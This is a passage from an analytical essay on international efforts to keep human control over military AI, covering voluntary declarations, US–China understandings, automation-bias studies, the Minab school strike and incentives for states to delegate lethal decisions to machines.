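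Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea had endorsed the Declaration by November 2023, but China, India, Israel, Russia and Ukraine had not (U.S. State Department, 2023). Ireland and Turkey both endorsed it but still disagreed about human control, taking opposing positions in Geneva in 2026. Austria, a leader of the push for a treaty, agreed to help chair the working groups, so it evidently did not see the Declaration as a substitute for binding rules.

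The Declaration's status since Trump returned to office in January 2025 is unclear. The United States does not appear to have renounced it, but the June 2026 memorandum, which sets out how agencies should govern military AI, does not mention it.

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea launched the REAIM summits to bring in a wider group of governments. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague in 2023. They committed to keeping people responsible and accountable for decisions made with AI. They also supported human oversight while acknowledging that people have limited time and capacity, and warned that forces slow to adopt AI might be at a military disadvantage. The Call to Action, the only REAIM text that both the United States and China accepted, therefore recognised the conflict between oversight and speed but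 did not resolve it.

The Blueprint for Action from the September 2024 Seoul summit used language closer to that of the Geneva talks. It called for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. About 60 governments endorsed it, including the United States. China attended the summit but did not endorse the document.

In February 2026, at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed principles that affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and encouraged clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China signed. The principles do not seem to require more of a commander than the Seoul text, so the United States probably refused more because of the change of administration than because of the wording.

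The UN has also recently discussed military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes these discussions as a new forum for norms. All UN members can take part, including those that did not join the Declaration, but the United States and Russia opposed General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2025.

### Understandings between the United States and China

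In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China thus accepted part of a provision that the United States had removed from the Declaration a year earlier. The original provision, from February 2023, also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so it does not rule out software that detects an attack, assesses it and recommends a response to a president with a few minutes to decide. It does not apply to conventional weapons.

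Guidance accompanying Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* of October 2024 barred American agencies from removing the human from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". This shows how easily a successor can cancel a written commitment, though it does not mean that software may now launch American nuclear weapons.

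Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, hours before the Geneva review conference ended, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that military decisions that use AI should involve humans. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that he counted the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

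Accounts of what the leaders agreed differ in scope. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quoted Bessent as referring to "any military decisions" made by "SI", short for super intelligence. Taken literally, this wording might exclude the simpler software that already selects targets. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) described a narrower agreement that AI should not launch major strikes on its own, and noted that neither side had explained how it would work. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), was broader and vaguer, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America (November 2026) did not find the agreement on military decisions in any written statement released after the talks.

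Even in its broadest version of the commitment, the United States promises only that humans will be "involved", a word that also covers a commander who switches on a weapon and leaves it to search a town and strike. Because the agreement has no written text, neither government can show that the other has broken it, or even that the two understood it in the same way.

### Strengths and weaknesses of voluntary commitments

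Supporters of voluntary norms can argue that states agree on them faster. The Declaration attracted 32 states in less than nine months, while the Geneva talks took more than a decade to agree on a definition. A state that dislikes a political declaration can decline to join but cannot stop others from joining. Declarations can also cover decision-support systems, which the talks on autonomous weapons mostly leave aside.

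These commitments may also spread good practice. Steene and Jenks cite the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example of the oversight that endorsing states should adopt, and a government with no such procedure could copy it. It is difficult to tell how many have, because states promised to release "appropriate information" about what they do, and each decides what is appropriate. The Declaration's transparency measure requires only that a state's own defence personnel be able to audit its systems, and Steene and Jenks state that it gives outsiders no such access.

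The claim that voluntary norms appeal to major powers looks weaker than it did in 2023. The United States and China have both endorsed only the mildest of the REAIM texts, and by 2026 both had stopped signing. Their bilateral understandings support the informal approach better, since a treaty negotiation would probably not have produced the Lima statement so quickly. But that statement covers a decision that neither government had an obvious interest in handing to a machine. They have agreed on far less about conventional targeting, where faster decisions bring a clearer advantage.

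Voluntary commitments are also easy to abandon. The Pentagon can reissue its directive with a deputy secretary's signature, and an American president needs no one's consent to ignore the Declaration. States can also leave treaties, and several European states decided in 2025 to leave the convention banning anti-personnel mines, but they had to give six months' notice and explain their reasons.

Directive 3000.09 nevertheless probably restrains American forces more than any of the international texts, because an official who fields an autonomous weapon without the required approvals disobeys an order, while a government that neglects the Declaration faces at most criticism from other states. But the directive restrains them only as long as the department keeps it, and the department is now rewriting it under instructions to speed up AI adoption.

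## Whether human control can survive a race for speed

A government may sincerely want human control and still give it up if it believes that slower forces lose. The pessimistic argument, that no standard of human control can last, has three premises:

- The side that decides faster wins.
- Human review adds a delay that armed forces cannot remove.
- No state can trust its rival to accept that delay, or check whether it has.

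If all three are true, states will drop human review one after another, whatever agreements they have signed. But none of them is true of every kind of attack.

### The value of deciding faster

Altmann and Sauer (2017) want a ban on autonomous weapons, but in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* they explain why speed is attractive. A remotely controlled aircraft has to wait for signals to travel to its operator and back, and for the operator to think. An aircraft that selects its own targets avoids both delays. They quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only in "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. Work conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

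The premise that war moves too fast for human control fits missile defence best, because a gun that waits for approval may fire too late. It fits planned strikes much less well. A headquarters or a bridge will still be there in an hour, so the attacker usually loses little by spending another hour on checks. Speed does help against targets that move, such as mobile launchers, and it can help a whole campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American officials valued fast targeting because it let them keep striking before Iranian forces could recover. But a force that wants more strikes per day can also hire more people to review them, which it cannot do while a missile is in the air.

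Fast reactions may also start a war that neither side wants. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other during a crisis. Each swarm's software has a split second to respond to signs of an attack and might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Neither side can test this encounter beforehand, since neither has the other's software. Altmann and Sauer compare the encounter to two booksellers' pricing algorithms, which in 2011 pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon, and to the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010. Automatic circuit breakers halted trading during the crash, but no authority could halt two armies.

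Human delay has prevented disasters before. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warned that pressure to fight at machine speed, combined with automation bias, could raise the risk of unintended escalation. They also thought that some uses of automation could give leaders more time in a crisis.

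Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how this pressure could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. A state that expects to lose a conventional war quickly might plan to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, or authorise lower-level commanders in advance to launch them. He also gives reasons to doubt that states would do this. Leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, armed forces want weapons that work, and a state confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less need to take such risks.

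The escalation argument relies on analogies, because nobody has yet seen two large autonomous forces interact in a crisis. It is still a serious objection to the premise, since a force can win every exchange of fire and be worse off for having started the war.

### Moving the decision forward

Human review can be too slow to stop a missile attack, though adding people can sometimes solve the problem. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second. The crew has 50 seconds before impact. If each decision to fire takes 20 seconds, one person can complete two. Ten missiles arriving together would require 200 seconds of decision time, which five people working in parallel could just manage. If the missiles flew three times as fast, the crew would have less than 17 seconds, too little for anyone to complete even one decision.

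Now suppose an officer checks the area first and authorises the gun to engage incoming missiles in one sector for the next ten minutes. The gun can then engage ten missiles without waiting for anyone. After ten minutes, the officer must check again before renewing the authorisation. The human decision takes just as long, but it happens before the missiles approach.

This works only if the officer can foresee what might enter the sector. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes, so the officer needs to know about air traffic far beyond the 15 kilometres at which the radar detects missiles. Otherwise the passengers' safety depends on the software recognising an airliner. But keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee a better result. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin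 (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

The same approach is used in Ukraine, where jammers often break the radio link that many attack drones depend on as they near their targets. With autonomous terminal guidance, the pilot selects a particular vehicle on the screen and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight. A person has still chosen the target, so this takes away much less control than a drone that searches for targets itself. But once the link is gone, nobody can call off the strike if civilians appear or the software locks on to the wrong vehicle. The next technical step would let the drone find another target when it loses the first, which would remove the human choice as well. Both sides also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable,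 which radio jamming cannot disrupt. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it keeps the pilot in control, so jamming does not make autonomy the only option.

### Approval without review

A force can also remove the delay by shortening the approval step until it means little. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects. One of his sources, quoted in Longreads (2024), said personnel often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male. At that rate an officer could approve 180 targets an hour.

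According to The Conversation, the Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine targets independently. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute the way Lavender was used to the level of confidence that commanders accepted before a strike. The 20-second figure is therefore not an established average. But their explanation also raises a problem of control. If commanders set a threshold for everyone the software marked, they made a general judgement when the law may have required them to assess each person individually.

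Experiments give a better idea of how people respond to a machine's advice under time pressure. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten aircraft with partly or fully hidden features, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI or a human analyst and described it as either well tested or still in testing.

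People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. People also switched more often when the images were harder. These figures measure reliance on the advice, not error, since some people were right to switch.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample of similar age and education, on easier rounds in which participants could check the answer themselves. When the AI was wrong, their model predicted that cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. This suggests that training may help, although the study could not isolate its effect. Both groups also rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the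 time.

The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes. An officer working through hundreds of real targets faces fatigue, pressure from superiors and a system that has usually been right. The system's record may make the officer worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

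American forces used such a system on a large scale in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted communications and other data, and helps commanders choose targets and weapons. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Klare reported that officers supposedly reviewed every target, but the Pentagon has not shown how long they took.

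On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The building had once been part of a military site. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises *Los Angeles Times* reporting that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool not connected to the official target database. Officials reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. It is unclear whether anyone did an optional check of the underlying intelligence.

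AI's role is less certain. In March officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But in September Bloomberg described an unpublished Pentagon review in which investigators listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

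These accounts are compatible. A database held an outdated entry, software may have proposed it as a target, and a person probably approved it without discovering that the building was a school. If so, the human in the loop lacked the information that Article 36's standard requires. The school was a fixed building, so the attackers would have lost very little by taking longer to check.

When software reduces hours of work to minutes, a force could spend the time saved on checking, but commanders can choose to use it for more strikes instead. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that after Minab, US Central Command tightened its procedures and used more AI to verify intelligence. This could catch outdated entries, but it also gives officers a second automated system to trust.

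Speed and human review therefore conflict less often than pessimists assume. The conflict is hardest to avoid when a moving target is near civilians, especially if jamming cuts the communications link.

### Whether rivals would hold back

Even where restraint is possible, a state may fear being the only one to practise it. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose to keep human review or to delegate decisions to machines. The numbers here are invented, and a higher number is better for the state that receives it.

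| Choices | Payoffs if delegation only brings speed (A, B) | Payoffs if delegation also risks accidental war (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep review | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A delegates, B keeps review | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| A keeps review, B delegates | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Both delegate | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

If delegation brings only speed, each state does better by delegating, whether or not its rival does. Both therefore delegate and receive a payoff of 2, although each would receive 3 if neither delegated.

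Now suppose that delegation by either state creates a risk of accidental war, which lowers both states' payoffs by 2 points on average. Delegating alone then yields 2, less than mutual restraint, so a state that trusts its rival to keep human review has no reason to delegate. A state that expects its rival to delegate will still delegate too, because that yields 0 and restraint yields −2. With these numbers, a state should keep human review only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Work's remarks in 2016 fit this situation, since he preferred restraint but would reconsider if a competitor delegated.

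If a confrontation between two autonomous forces were dangerous enough, a state would do better to keep human control even against a rival that had given it up. Altmann and Sauer's account of swarms suggests that it could be, but governments would have to believe this before an accident showed it to be true. More than two states would also need reassurance, because software is easy to copy or steal, and Altmann and Sauer expected any country that was developing armed drones to be able to build autonomous ones.

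A state can't easily assure others that its weapons are under human control, because autonomy is mostly software. An autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may look identical, and the difference could be a single checkbox on a screen. Altmann and Sauer doubted that any state would open its weapons' software to inspectors. Even if one did, it could change the software back minutes after they left.

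They proposed instead that each weapon carry a "glass box", a secure record of the data passed between the weapon and its operators. If other states suspected a violation, an international body could ask for the encrypted record. This check would come only after an attack, and a record that an officer pressed a button would not show what the officer understood. States would also have to keep much better records than they do now. An American military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

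Rules about behaviour would be easier to check than rules about software. Horowitz suggests that states share information about the systems they deploy under an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. States could also agree to keep swarms apart, and each could observe whether the other complied. Altmann and Sauer considered limits on swarm encounters but thought the loss of military capability would make them unacceptable.

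Past rules suggest that states' compliance with a ban depends more on how much military advantage they give up than on whether others can verify it. In 1995 the parties to the CCW banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban has largely held, although the treaty has no inspection system. The ban left armed forces free to use lasers for measuring distances and guiding weapons, and they had other ways to disable enemy soldiers.

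The London Protocol of 1936 required a much larger sacrifice. It generally forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were in a place of safety. To comply, a submarine usually had to surface and give up its concealment, which exposed it to aircraft and armed merchant ships. Germany accepted the rule in 1936 and abandoned it early in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The rule failed even though everyone could see the sinkings.

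Limits on where and for how long a missile defence system may operate resemble the laser ban, because they take away little that a navy needs. A rule that a person must approve every engagement by a drone under heavy jamming is closer to the submarine rule. A state at war would face strong pressure to break it, even if it had signed in good faith.

### New pressure in the United States

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the American military's drone operations. A four-star officer will lead it (TechSpot, *Pentagon unveils AutoWarCom, a new four-star command*, 2026), and each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). An internal memo of 30 November aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent,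 *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

The command does not by itself change how much human judgement American weapons require. But Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants cheaper autonomous systems to replace some costly conventional ones. The more of these weapons it buys, the more people it would need to supervise each one closely. Rivals know about the new command but cannot see what limits its software will contain, so they may assume it will have few or none.

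The Pentagon has also put pressure on a supplier that set its own limits. In 2026 the US military barred the AI company Anthropic from providing services because, Klare reported, the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic's Claude model had nevertheless been part of Maven since late 2024, helping commanders generate and rank lists of targets, which people then had to approve. Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in selecting the Minab school, according to heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*. By May the Pentagon had recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role. A company that alone refuses such work, like a state that alone keeps human review, may lose its place to a competitor without preventing the work.
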